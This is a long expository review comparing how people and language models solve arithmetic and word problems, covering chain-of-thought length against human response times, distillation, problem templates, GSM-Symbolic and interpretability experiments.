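*PNAS*, which published the study, later printed three critical letters, each with a reply. In one, Dujmović argues that two systems can perform alike without sharing a mechanism. For example, a bird and a car both take longer to travel further, but the bird flaps its wings and the car has an engine.

In Hu and Wang's account of the exchange, de Varda and colleagues reply that the match is a real finding that needs an explanation, but defend it only at the "rational" level, not the algorithmic one. The rational level concerns how a solver with limited resources should divide its effort. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, sets out a simple version of the idea. Let V(now) be the value of giving the best answer found so far, V(next) the value after one more step of thinking, and k the cost of that step. The solver should continue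 as long as

E[V(next) − V(now)] > k,

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose someone is 90% sure that 47 + 38 is 85 and expects a check to raise this to 95%. They should check if those five percentage points are worth a few more seconds.

This rule doesn't specify how the solver adds or checks, so solvers with different algorithms could all divide their effort sensibly. In Marr's terms, the claim is closer to the computational level than to the algorithmic one. The researchers don't claim more than this, and MIT News reports that they still want to know whether models and brains represent information similarly and how those representations become solutions.

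The reply answers Dujmović, but it makes the finding less relevant to mechanisms, because almost any solver that works in steps and stops when finished will do more work on problems that need more steps.

### Whether the written text reflects the calculation

In another letter, Y. Hu questions whether the length of a chain of thought measures computation at all. The text may help the model produce later text without faithfully representing how it reaches the answer. De Varda and colleagues reply that a chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful for its length to predict how long people take. Psychologists likewise learn from people's spoken accounts of their thinking without assuming that these are complete. The researchers also told MIT News that the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so they suspect that the model computes in a non-linguistic form.

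Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* gives some support to the objection. It used probes to detect when a model already had its final answer but kept writing. How often this happened depended on task difficulty. Stopping the model early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

A long chain of thought may therefore include a lot of text that the model didn't need, so twice as many tokens needn't mean twice as much calculation. The reply could still be right, because the unnecessary text could also grow with difficulty, just as people may spend longer checking a hard sum. In arithmetic, the intervention experiments described earlier are better evidence than the length of the text, because they show that models use some of their written steps.

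### Learned habits of writing

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the argument depends on a causal link that correlations can't establish. If a model writes more because a hard problem requires more computation, changing how much it writes should affect its accuracy.

GPT-OSS-120B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI with a setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort. Hu and Wang report that changing the setting had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about trivial problems such as 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues concluded that the model may have learned how much to write for different problems, rather than adjusting its effort as it works.

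De Varda and colleagues reply that the length of the text is related to accuracy and varies with several known sources of difficulty. They treat the case of 2 + 2 as a floor effect, in which a model may write a minimum amount about even the easiest problems and still write more about harder ones.

A model could produce the same correlation by imitating its training text, without adjusting its effort to the difficulty of the problem. Human explanations of hard sums are probably longer than explanations of easy ones, and a model trained on them could learn to write more for hard sums. To rule this out, researchers would need to find a pattern in the token counts that imitation wouldn't produce.

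### Four comparisons within arithmetic

Hu and Wang looked for such a pattern in GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, using the arithmetic problems from the original study. They compared addition with subtraction, sums that need no carry with sums that do, two-number problems with three-number problems, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. They made each comparison separately for problems written in digits and problems written in words.

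People took longer on the harder version in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Two models were compared at three effort settings, and they wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. In the other, the smaller model wrote almost exactly the same amount for one-digit and two-digit numbers spelled out as words.

The 48 results are not independent. The effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic, so the three settings gave nearly the same 16 comparisons. Those 16 come from two related models that solved the same problems.

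Problem length also explains some of the differences. A problem with three numbers is longer than one with two, so a model that repeats the problem before solving it will write more. Repeating "forty-seven" also takes more tokens than repeating "seven", but GPT-OSS uses a single token for each when they are written as 47 and 7.

The carry comparison is more interesting because 47 + 38 and 41 + 38 are equally long, but only the first needs a carry. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if carrying had no effect.

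| Extra effort for a carry | People | Both models together | GPT-OSS-120B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in digits | p = 0.007 | p ≈ 0.08 | p < 0.03 |
| Problems in words | p = 0.26 | p > 0.23 | – |

Carrying reliably slowed people only when the problems were in digits. The larger model also wrote reliably more about carries when the problems were in digits. Hu and Wang take this as evidence against a general habit of writing, since such a habit would not obviously have a larger effect in one format than in the other. They add that the larger model matched people better than the smaller one did.

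The evidence is weaker than this suggests. A significant effect in one format but not the other is weak evidence that the formats differ, as with the brain scans of small and large sums. Hu and Wang report no direct test of that difference, either for people or for models. Two models are also too few to show that larger models are more human-like. The larger digits in sums with a carry may explain part of the effect in models, as they seem to in people.

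### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang also claim that the match between token counts and response times doesn't depend on the effort setting. For each model, task and setting, they calculated

r = Corr(log C, log T),

where C is the number of tokens a model wrote about each problem and T is how long people took over it. The average correlation was about 0.51 at all three settings.

Hu and Wang used Bayes factors to test whether the setting made any difference. A Bayes factor here is the probability of the data if the setting matters, divided by their probability if it doesn't. The three comparisons between settings gave 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, so the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference as if it did. By convention, a ratio below three is inconclusive. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, one for each combination of model and task. Hu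 and Wang acknowledge this and put more weight on how close the averages were.

But on arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at the high effort setting as at the low one, so the average correlations had little chance to differ. Hu and Wang write in their methods that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the text. By that standard, they have not shown that effort makes no difference in arithmetic.

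They interpret the setting as a maximum that a model doesn't reach when a problem needs only a little text. That is plausible for short sums. It would also weaken the objection by Vankov and colleagues, because if the setting hardly changed the length of the text in their experiment either, we wouldn't expect it to change accuracy.

Wang proposes a better experiment, in which researchers would give the same model the same problem many times, set a random token limit for each run, and ask for an answer when the limit is reached. If accuracy rose with the limit, the additional text would be helping the model solve the problem. If accuracy stopped rising while the text kept getting longer, the text after that point would be habit or unnecessary checking.

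### What happens when a model learns by imitation

A change in training had a much larger effect than the effort setting. In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate the written output of a larger "teacher". *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with six students trained on its chains of thought. It also tested DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and the six students as they were before distillation.

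| Models | Average correlation with human times | Arithmetic accuracy, in digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Six models before distillation | 0.53 | 97.8% |
| The same six after distillation | 0.34 | 98.2% |

The correlations are averages over the six tasks other than ARC, so the fall may have been larger or smaller in arithmetic. The students remained just as accurate at arithmetic, and on average they wrote about as much as the teacher. But Hu and colleagues also compared which problems within each task made a model write more or less than usual. On this measure, the students' correlation with R1 was only 0.32, compared with 0.39 before distillation, although the drop was not statistically significant.

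Hu and colleagues conclude that models acquire human-like effort through reinforcement learning, not imitation. They argue that reinforcement learning rewards long reasoning only when it leads to a correct answer. A model trained by imitation gets the same training signal for a crucial step as for filler, so it learns the style of long reasoning without learning when to use it.

The fall in correlation from teacher to students fits this explanation, but the other rows of the table fit it less well. The six original models had not been trained to write long chains of thought, yet their correlation was still 0.53, so most of the resemblance to human response times seems to exist without this training. The comparison before and after distillation is also inconsistent, because the researchers counted the whole output for the original models but only the reasoning before the answer for R1 and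 the students.

They also propose a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which distillation multiplies the length of a model's output by about 2.44 regardless of how hard the problem is. This can't explain the fall in the correlation. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much about every problem, then

log(2.44 × C) = log 2.44 + log C.

If every value rose by the same amount, the correlation would not change. The figure of 2.44 is an average comparison between whole models. For the correlation to fall, distillation must have lengthened the output much more on some problems than on others, in a way that didn't follow how hard the problems are for people.

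Whatever caused the fall, models with nearly the same arithmetic accuracy can differ greatly in how they distribute their text across problems. The length of a chain of thought depends partly on how a model learned to write, which supports Hu's and Vankov's concerns.

### Effort on failed attempts

Even when models and people take longer on the same problems, they may differ in when they give up. Wang tested this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using data from the original study. A comparison across different problems would be misleading, because hard problems both take longer and produce more failures. Wang therefore used a regression of roughly this form:

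log t = (solver) + (problem) + β · c.

Here t is the time or number of tokens, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first two terms allow for slow solvers and hard problems. If β is positive, right answers took longer than wrong answers to the same problem. The table converts Wang's estimates for people and for six reasoning models into percentages.

| Task | People | Reasoning models |
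|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | Successes 27% longer | Failures 31% longer |
| Intuitive judgements | Successes 11% longer (not significant) | Failures 39% longer |
| Relational problems | Successes 52% longer | Successes 36% longer |

The contrast between people and models is clearest for ARC. People who failed had often stopped early, although some had worked for a long time. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Models tended to write more when they failed than when they succeeded, and their failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang adjusted for length.

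The relational problems don't show the same reversal. When Wang analysed people and models separately, both took longer on successful attempts. When he analysed them together on the problems they shared, the models took longer on failed attempts. Each model had made only five to eight mistakes on this task, so neither result is reliable. The analysis of all three tasks is also limited because each model tried each problem only once, so it compares different models on the same problem instead of repeated attempts by one model.

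If the contrast for ARC holds up, it counts against the claim that people and models are similar at the rational level. The same problems may be hard for both, but people and models may differ in when they treat further effort as worthwhile. Wang suggests that models may continue because they still treat another step as likely to help, or because training rewarded length itself.

It is unknown whether this happens in arithmetic. Wang left out the arithmetic problems because the reasoning models solved all of them, leaving no failures to compare. Models would make enough mistakes on the very long sums described earlier, but people would probably need shorter ones, which would make it harder to compare models and people on the same problems.

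### What token counts can show about a sum

The carry effect in GPT-OSS's token counts must come from the steps it writes out. When it writes "41 + 38 = 79" or "47 + 38 = 85", each answer is one token, so the carry does not make the line longer. The model can only write more about the second sum by adding something else, such as splitting the numbers into tens and units, mentioning the carry, or checking the result.

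People can take longer on a harder problem even within a single unspoken step. For instance, they take longer to recall 7 + 8 than 1 + 8. A person could therefore take longer over 47 + 38 because one step is slow, and a model because it writes more text, but response times and token counts alone would not show this difference. Sorting the model's additional text by content would show which steps it adds. If the model mostly wrote out the carry, that would resemble the column method, but if it mostly checked an answer it already had, the longer text would not show that the sum was harder to compute.

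Token counts also can't show which calculation a model performs inside a forward pass. A model that combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit and a model that adds angles on a helix could both write "47 + 38 = 85" using the same number of tokens.

The four comparisons also don't cover the problem-size effect in small sums, where people take longer on 4 + 3 than on 3 + 2. Supporters of retrieval and of fast counting disagree about what causes this effect. A reasoning model could write the same number of tokens about both sums. If it consistently wrote more about 4 + 3, the resemblance to people would be harder to attribute to the number of steps the task requires, because neither sum needs a carry or an intermediate result.

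## Templates in word problems and equations

Most of the problems so far had their operations written out. In a word problem, the solver first has to work out what to add or subtract. For example, 47 + 38 − 29 could become this story: "Maya has 47 stickers. Her brother gives her 38 more. She then gives 29 to a friend. How many does she have now?"

*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues, 2024) divides solving a word problem into three stages. In text comprehension, the solver forms a mental model of the situation, in which Maya's collection grows and then shrinks. In solution planning, the solver turns this model into the expression 47 + 38 − 29. In solution execution, the solver calculates the answer, 56. People and language models could be similar at one stage and differ at another.

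### How people fill a template

In 1977 the psychologists Hinsley, Hayes and Simon asked people to sort algebra word problems into types. The participants largely agreed on the types, such as problems about river currents or interest. When the researchers read problems aloud one piece at a time, half of the participants named the right type after hearing less than a fifth of the text. After hearing the words "a river steamer", one participant expected the problem to compare travel upstream and downstream.

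Recognising a type early can also mislead people. Hinsley and colleagues wrote a long speed-and-time word problem about two drivers and included details typical of a triangle problem. Some participants treated it as a triangle problem, and one misread "four minutes" as "four miles", a length that could be a side of the triangle.

Mary Riley, James Greeno and Joan Heller argued in 1983 that children solve addition and subtraction stories with a few general templates. In a change problem, an amount grows or shrinks. In a combine problem, two amounts make up a total. In a compare problem, one amount is larger than another by some difference. In 1985 Walter Kintsch and Greeno described how a reader gets from sentences to such a template. The reader turns each phrase about a quantity into a set with slots for the kind of object, the number, the owner or time, and the set's role in the story. The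 sticker problem fills two change templates, one after the other.

| Sentence | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has 47 stickers | 47 | Start of the first change |
| Her brother gives her 38 more | 38 | Increase |
| (Not stated) | 85 | Result of the first change and start of the second |
| She then gives 29 to a friend | 29 | Decrease |
| How many does she have now? | ? | Result of the second change |

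The roles determine the plan, because the solver adds an increase and subtracts a decrease. The same template works for marbles or money, and for any numbers.

Children find some templates harder than others, even when the arithmetic is the same. If Alice has 5 apples, young children find it easier to work out how many she has left after giving 3 to Bob than how many Bob has if he has 3 fewer than she does. Riley and colleagues argue that this is because a child can act out a change by counting, while a comparison requires matching the members of one set to those of another.

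The difficulty may also lie in understanding the words. In 1983 Tom Hudson showed children a picture of five birds and three worms. Only about two-thirds of first graders could say how many more birds than worms there were, but all of them could say how many birds wouldn't get a worm if each bird tried to get one. The second question requires the same matching, so the children who missed the first could make the comparison but had trouble with the phrase "how many more".

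Some psychologists also use "schema" to mean a well-practised combination of particular numbers. In *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave Chinese schoolchildren sums to solve from left to right. Sums such as 8 + 12 + 6, which pass through a multiple of 10, took 3.5 seconds on average. The same numbers in a less convenient order, such as 8 + 6 + 12, took 6.5 seconds. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to automatic recall of combinations like 8 + 12, although 20 + 6 is also an easier second step than 14 + 12. Recalling such a combination is retrieval rather than use of a template, because the combination has no slots to fill.

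### Misleading words and persistent methods

Suppose Ben has 85 stickers, which is 29 more than Zoe has. To find Zoe's total, the solver has to subtract, although "more" suggests adding. In 1987 Anne Lewis and Richard Mayer found that students made more mistakes on such inconsistent problems than on consistent ones, in which Zoe has 29 fewer than Ben. This difference is called the consistency effect. Lewis and Mayer proposed that people prefer a comparison to begin with the unknown amount. If it doesn't, they have to reverse the comparison, and they sometimes make mistakes in doing so.

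Even among people, some solvers use a template and others respond to familiar words. In 1995 Mary Hegarty, Mayer and Christopher Monk found that unsuccessful solvers often went straight from the numbers and keywords to an operation, while successful solvers were more likely to build a mental model of the situation first. In a later memory test, successful solvers tended to remember who had more, and unsuccessful ones the keyword.

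A stored method can also persist after it has stopped being the best one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring off the first jar once and the third jar twice:

127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100.

After several problems that required this method, Luchins gave participants jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 2 × 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is much shorter. Most participants used the long method, while people without the practice nearly always found the short one. Luchins then asked for 25 units with jars of 28, 76 and 3. The long method gives 42 and only 28 − 3 works, yet many practised participants failed to solve the problem.

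*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) reports a comparable failure in models. The study changed problems about people working together, where the number of people matters, into problems about people walking together. If one person takes an hour to walk to town, for instance, three people walking together also take an hour, not 20 minutes. The models' accuracy fell significantly, and 52.8% of their errors came from using the method for the original problem. People found the changed problems easier than the originals.

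In Luchins's experiment, people acquired the habit through a few minutes of practice. The models had no such practice, so they presumably learned to associate the wording with a method during training. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, review other cases in which models keep to a learned pattern after the context has changed. One explanation they discuss is that training models to predict the next token favours completing common patterns. In people, by contrast, knowledge of walking may prevent the mistake, even if the words are similar.

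### Rules and spacing in equations

Equations leave out the story, but people still need a plan to solve them. The psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, combines facts in memory with rules that each link a condition to an action. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, it might work like this:

1. The equation matches a rule for the form [term] + [number] = [number]. The rule requests the answer to 20 − 5 from memory.
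2. Memory supplies 15, and another rule changes the equation to 3x = 15.
3. This matches a rule for [number] × [unknown] = [number], which requests 15 ÷ 3. Memory supplies 5.

The rules in ACT-R have slots for numbers, so they also solve 4x + 7 = 31, while each arithmetic fact contains specific numbers. ACT-R therefore uses something like a template to plan the solution and retrieves the result of each calculation.

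The model also predicts how long each retrieval takes. If A is a fact's activation and F is a constant, the time is

T = F · e^(−A).

Leaving aside the influence of context, activation depends on past use:

A = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d)),

where tⱼ is the time since the jth use and d, usually 0.5, determines how fast a memory fades. If a person has used one fact twice as often as another over the same period, the sum is twice as large. This raises A by ln 2, so retrieval takes half as long.

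In 2004 Yulin Qin, Anderson and colleagues scanned adolescents who were practising equations like these over several days. The model's predictions broadly matched activity in the regions that the researchers associated with retrieval, holding the equation in mind and typing the answer. But they fitted some of the model's parameters to the data, and a different model with similar steps might have fitted equally well.

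In 2010, David Landy and Robert Goldstone reported that spacing affects how people solve expressions such as 2 + 3 × 4, which is harder to explain with rules that respond only to an equation's symbols. People tended to start with the numbers that were closest together. In "2+3 × 4", that would mean adding first and getting 20 instead of 14. People also tended to multiply numbers that were close together, even if the sign between them was a plus.

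Landy and Goldstone argue that people group symbols partly by sight. This usually helps, because people write multiplied terms closer together than added ones, as in 3x + 5. The finding means that the rule a person applies can depend on the equation's appearance as well as its structure. It is still compatible with rules that have slots, since one could add a visual grouping step to ACT-R.

A language model receives text as tokens, so the spacing between terms could affect it only indirectly. An extra space can change the tokens, and the model could learn from text that closely spaced terms belong together. The earlier experiments on the order of operations inside Llama 3.2 3B did not vary the spacing.

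### Testing models at all three stages

Opedal and colleagues tested whether models have three biases known from children, one for each stage. They wrote a program to generate new problems, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. For each bias, they used 500 pairs of problems that differed in one respect. For comprehension, the wording matched the required operation in one problem but not in the other. For planning, one problem described changes and the other comparisons, with the same arithmetic. For calculation, one problem required a carry (or a borrow, in subtraction) and the other didn't, but both had the same answer.

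They ran 23 tests of each bias, 11 with models that answered directly and 12 with models that wrote out their steps. The table shows some of the results for models that wrote out their steps.

| Model | Consistent / inconsistent wording | Change / comparison | No carry / carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 67.0% / 28.6% | 79.4% / 48.0% | 73.8% / 78.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 82.8% / 61.4% | 99.0% / 76.2% | 97.0% / 95.8% |
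| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2% / 87.8% | 97.0% / 93.0% | 97.8% / 98.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4% / 72.4% | 99.2% / 91.4% | 99.6% / 99.6% |

The models did worse with inconsistent wording in all 23 tests, and the difference was significant in 20. They did significantly better on change problems than on comparison problems in 21 tests. Writing out the steps usually made both biases larger. The carry effect was significant in only one test.

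It is less certain that models lack a carry effect than that they have the other two biases. GPT-4 Turbo made only two mistakes in 500 on each kind of sum, too few to reveal a difference. Four smaller versions of Llama 2 were five to seven percentage points less accurate on sums with a carry when they answered directly, but at most one of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they wrote out their steps, two of the four were more accurate on sums with a carry. The best evidence against a carry effect comes from models that made many mistakes on both kinds of sum. Mistral 7B, for example, got 72.4% of sums right without a carry and 72.0% with one.

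The study measured only accuracy. In people, the carry effect also appears in response times, and the token counts in the previous section may contain a small equivalent. Opedal and colleagues couldn't compare the size of the models' biases with children's because they didn't have the problems the children were given. All the models they tested had come out by early 2024, so the results don't show whether newer models have the same biases.

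Opedal and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training data. In three public collections of word problems, they found an estimated 260 change problems but 18 comparisons, of which 15 were consistent and 3 inconsistent. Models may do better on the kinds of problem they have seen more often. Opedal and colleagues consider it possible, but less likely, that people and models comprehend and plan in similar ways.

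These explanations are partly compatible. Children also read more consistent problems than inconsistent ones, so both they and models might form stronger templates for the familiar kind. But models could also pick up the bias from text written by people who already have it. Opedal and colleagues suggest looking for biases that children have and adults don't, because adults wrote most of the training data.

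### Plans inside a model

A model might choose an operation before it calculates, or it might go from the words and numbers to an answer without a separate plan. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) first tested planning and calculation separately. For example, when asked the pay for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour, the model had to give either the expression 12 × (50/60) or its value, 10. In another version, the pay was x dollars an hour and the time was y minutes, and the model had to give x × (y/60).

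Without a chain of thought, models were better at giving the expression than at calculating its value. Writing out the steps in a chain of thought raised the accuracy of four models by an average of 58.7 percentage points in calculation, 17.6 in writing an expression with numbers and 6.7 in writing one with letters. Cheng and colleagues conclude that calculation causes most failures when models answer without a chain of thought.

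However, this comparison favours planning, because an expression takes several tokens and the model can use a new forward pass for each part of it, whereas a short number may take only one. Writing an expression is therefore a little like writing a chain of thought. Llama 3 8B also often failed at planning, giving the right expression with letters only 45.7% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then looked inside Llama 3 8B as it solved simple problems in one pass. Information about the operation, such as "add", reached the last position around layers 13 and 14. The numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, about the same layers as in Mamidanna and colleagues' experiments on plain three-number sums. The main calculation began in the MLP at layer 18. The earlier arrival of the operation might help explain why the small set of connections that Mamidanna and colleagues found was not enough for word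 problems.

To test the order of these stages, Cheng and colleagues transplanted activity from a story that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. If the plan arrives before the numbers, a transplant at the right layer should transfer the addition but not the 5 and the 3, shifting the model's output towards 11 + 7 = 18. The probability of 18 rose from layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell from layer 15, when the 5 and 3 arrived. After that, the model's output shifted increasingly towards 8, the answer to the first story.

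In a second experiment, the original story used letters instead of numbers and its answer was x − y, so the transplanted activity couldn't include any numbers. When Cheng and colleagues moved this activity into a story that required 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. This worked about equally well when the two stories had different wording. Transplanting activity from multiplication and division stories also changed the model's answers to addition stories.

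This is good causal evidence of a plan that the model can apply to new numbers, but the plan in these examples contains little more than the choice of an operation. A change template also assigns each number a role, such as start or decrease. Because the 5 came before the 3 in the example, the model could get 2 by subtracting the second number from the first, or the smaller from the larger, whatever their roles in the original story. A better test would transplant the plan y − x into a story in which the first number is 47 and the second is 38. The answer should become −9 if the plan assigns roles to the numbers, but it might be 9 if the plan is only "subtract".

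### Planning several steps ahead

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied longer plans by training a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on artificial school math problems. A problem might state, in random order, how the numbers of bags, classrooms and schools depend on one another, and then ask for one of those numbers. The researchers used modular arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 22 to keep the calculations easy. The training solutions contained only the steps needed for the answer.

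The harder problems had at least 90 trillion possible solution templates, where solutions that differ only in details such as names and numbers share a template. The model had roughly 100 million parameters, so it couldn't have stored them all. Ye and colleagues also excluded the test problems' templates from training. The model still solved 99% of problems of familiar length. It was trained on problems with at most 21 operations but could also solve problems with up to 32, though less reliably as the problems got longer.

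This rules out memorizing whole solutions as the model's general method, but the model could still be combining smaller templates, much as the sticker problem combines two changes. Every training solution defined one quantity at a time from those already known, so the model could have learned a template for a single step and a way of choosing the next step.

The model seems to do some of this choosing before it writes. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. The shortest solution computes X and Y but not E. The trained model almost always left out unnecessary quantities like E. A probe at the end of the question identified which quantities the answer required with at least 94.7% accuracy on the standard problems. The same kind of probe did much worse on an untrained model.

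The probe also helped explain mistakes. Ye and colleagues looked at unnecessary quantities in the model's written solutions to a harder set of problems. The probe had already classified between 51% and 83% of these quantities as necessary, depending on the problems. The unnecessary steps therefore often began with a faulty plan rather than a random choice of token. But Ye and colleagues didn't alter the plan to see whether the solution changed, so this evidence is weaker than that from Cheng's transplants.

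Ye and colleagues compare this to the way people work out what they need before calculating. But people usually start from the question and work backwards, ignoring quantities that don't matter, while the model, they note, also represented dependencies between quantities that had nothing to do with the question. Probes could read these dependencies even when the question came first and the model could have ignored them. The researchers collected no data from people, though, and a person who reads a long problem before reaching its question might also notice connections that turn out to be irrelevant.

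### What changes when the names and numbers change

If a model has a template with slots, new names and numbers shouldn't affect its plan. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* with 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. They replaced the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each and gave them to 25 models, which wrote out their steps.

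Accuracy varied between sets of versions, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was above the centre of the range for the new versions. Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Adding steps reduced accuracy further. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

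In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others:

log-odds of a correct answer = uᵢ + βv + δγ.

Here uᵢ is the baseline for problem i, and v is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version, so β measures the effect of changing the problem. Without the last term, β was significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

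The last term accounts for larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained larger whole numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n.

For the sticker problem, γ is 1.67 + 1.58 + 1.46, or about 4.7. Changing the numbers to 470, 380 and 290 would raise γ by one for each extra digit, to 7.7, without changing the plan. After this correction, the effect of changing the problem was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect.

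These four models may therefore have chosen the right plan and miscalculated. The others seem to have had different problems. Gemma 2B did better when the worked examples listed the known quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Learned patterns were the best explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. They acknowledge that they based these diagnoses only on the models' behaviour.

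The re-evaluation doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a small drop may not be statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most models did better on the originals than on the new versions. But all the models were tested on the same 100 originals. If these had smaller numbers than the new versions, or if many of the models had seen them during training, we would expect most models to do better on them. We therefore can't infer from the agreement between models how much of the drop comes from poor planning.

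Długosz and colleagues also left out the most informative test of planning, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added details that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

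Accuracy fell for every model on problems like this, by more than 65% in the worst case. Most models improved little even when the prompt began with eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail. Larger numbers can't explain the kiwi answer, because the models did the arithmetic correctly but chose the wrong steps.

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that changing the names in a problem wouldn't affect a student who understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any students. People can also use irrelevant details, as some of Hinsley's participants did with the triangle. Without human results for the same problems, we can't tell whether models are more easily misled than people. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

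### Slots or familiar wording

"Template" can mean a structure with slots or a habit that familiar wording triggers. In people, the two often go together. The words "a river steamer" bring a type of problem to mind before the listener knows any of the numbers, and the template for that type has slots for them. The wording helps people choose a template, but they still need its structure to apply it.

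Models seem to have at least a simple version of both. Cheng's transplants show that Llama 3 8B can apply an operation from one story to the numbers in another, which it couldn't do if it only linked particular words to answers. The walking and kiwi problems show that wording can lead a model to choose the wrong template. A model can still fill the slots of a wrong template correctly, so GSM-Symbolic's results are compatible with slots.

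The word "template" fits both people and models if it means a plan that works with different numbers. There is less evidence that models have the richer templates that Riley, Greeno and Kintsch described, in which every number has a role in a situation. Keeping track of these roles lets a person see that the small kiwis are still kiwis, or that Zoe must have fewer stickers than Ben. Ye's model tracked dependencies between many quantities, but it learned from artificial problems with a fixed format, and nobody has shown that it uses roles such as "start" and "decrease". People don't always use roles. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may be more like Hegarty's unsuccessful solvers, who went straight from keywords to operations, than like the solvers who pictured the situation first.

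## When matching behaviour is evidence of a matching mechanism

Suppose a language model, like people, is less accurate on 47 + 38 than on 41 + 38. The model may be carrying a 1 as people do, but this carry effect has at least four other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Why the model finds carries harder | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared algorithm | It adds column by column and passes on a 1, as people do | Erasing the carried 1 inside the model turns 85 into 75 |
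| Shared demands of the task | A column that receives a carry depends on more digits, whatever the method | A network trained only on correct, computer-generated sums still finds carries harder, even if it has no human-like carry |
| Imitation of human text | People make more mistakes on these sums, and the model learned from their writing | The effect disappears in a network trained only on correct, computer-generated sums |
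| Stored answers or fragments | It has seen more of the sums without carries | A common sum with a carry, such as 25 + 25, is easier than a rare one without, such as 62 + 31 |
| Artefact of measurement | Carries coincide with something else in the test, such as longer answers | The effect disappears when the answers are equally long and the numbers are split into tokens in the same way |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A model might store the sums of single digits and also carry between columns, as many people do. The small transformer that Qiu and colleagues trained only on addition was slower to learn sums with carries, which supports the task-based explanation. The evidence for a shared algorithm is weaker, since Dalton's attempts to swap a carry inside Olmo mostly failed.

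*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), which tests multiplication in Alibaba's Qwen models, shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations from answers alone. The smaller models did better on problems that are common in text, as expected if they had stored the answers. Carrying reduced accuracy more in the larger models, and their wrong answers were more often off by a multiple of ten, such as 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29. The paper interprets both findings as signs that larger models use something closer to long multiplication. But a solver that gets the last digit right and slightly overestimates the answer's size could also produce 1006.

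### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone can't identify a mental representation. Psychologists were then debating whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. Anderson pointed out that experiments test a representation only together with the processes that use it, so a theorist who changes the representation can keep the predicted behaviour the same by also changing the processes.

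Suppose one solver represents each number n directly and combines two numbers with the operation g. Another solver represents n as f(n), where f gives every number its own code. The second solver will produce matching answers if it uses the operation

g*(x, y) = f(g(f⁻¹(x), f⁻¹(y))).

The second solver can decode both numbers, combine them as the first solver would, and encode the result. Sometimes it can work on the encoded numbers directly. If f(n) is 2ⁿ, for example, it can multiply them, because 2⁴⁷ × 2³⁸ = 2⁸⁵. We can't tell from its answers whether it adds numbers or multiplies powers of two.

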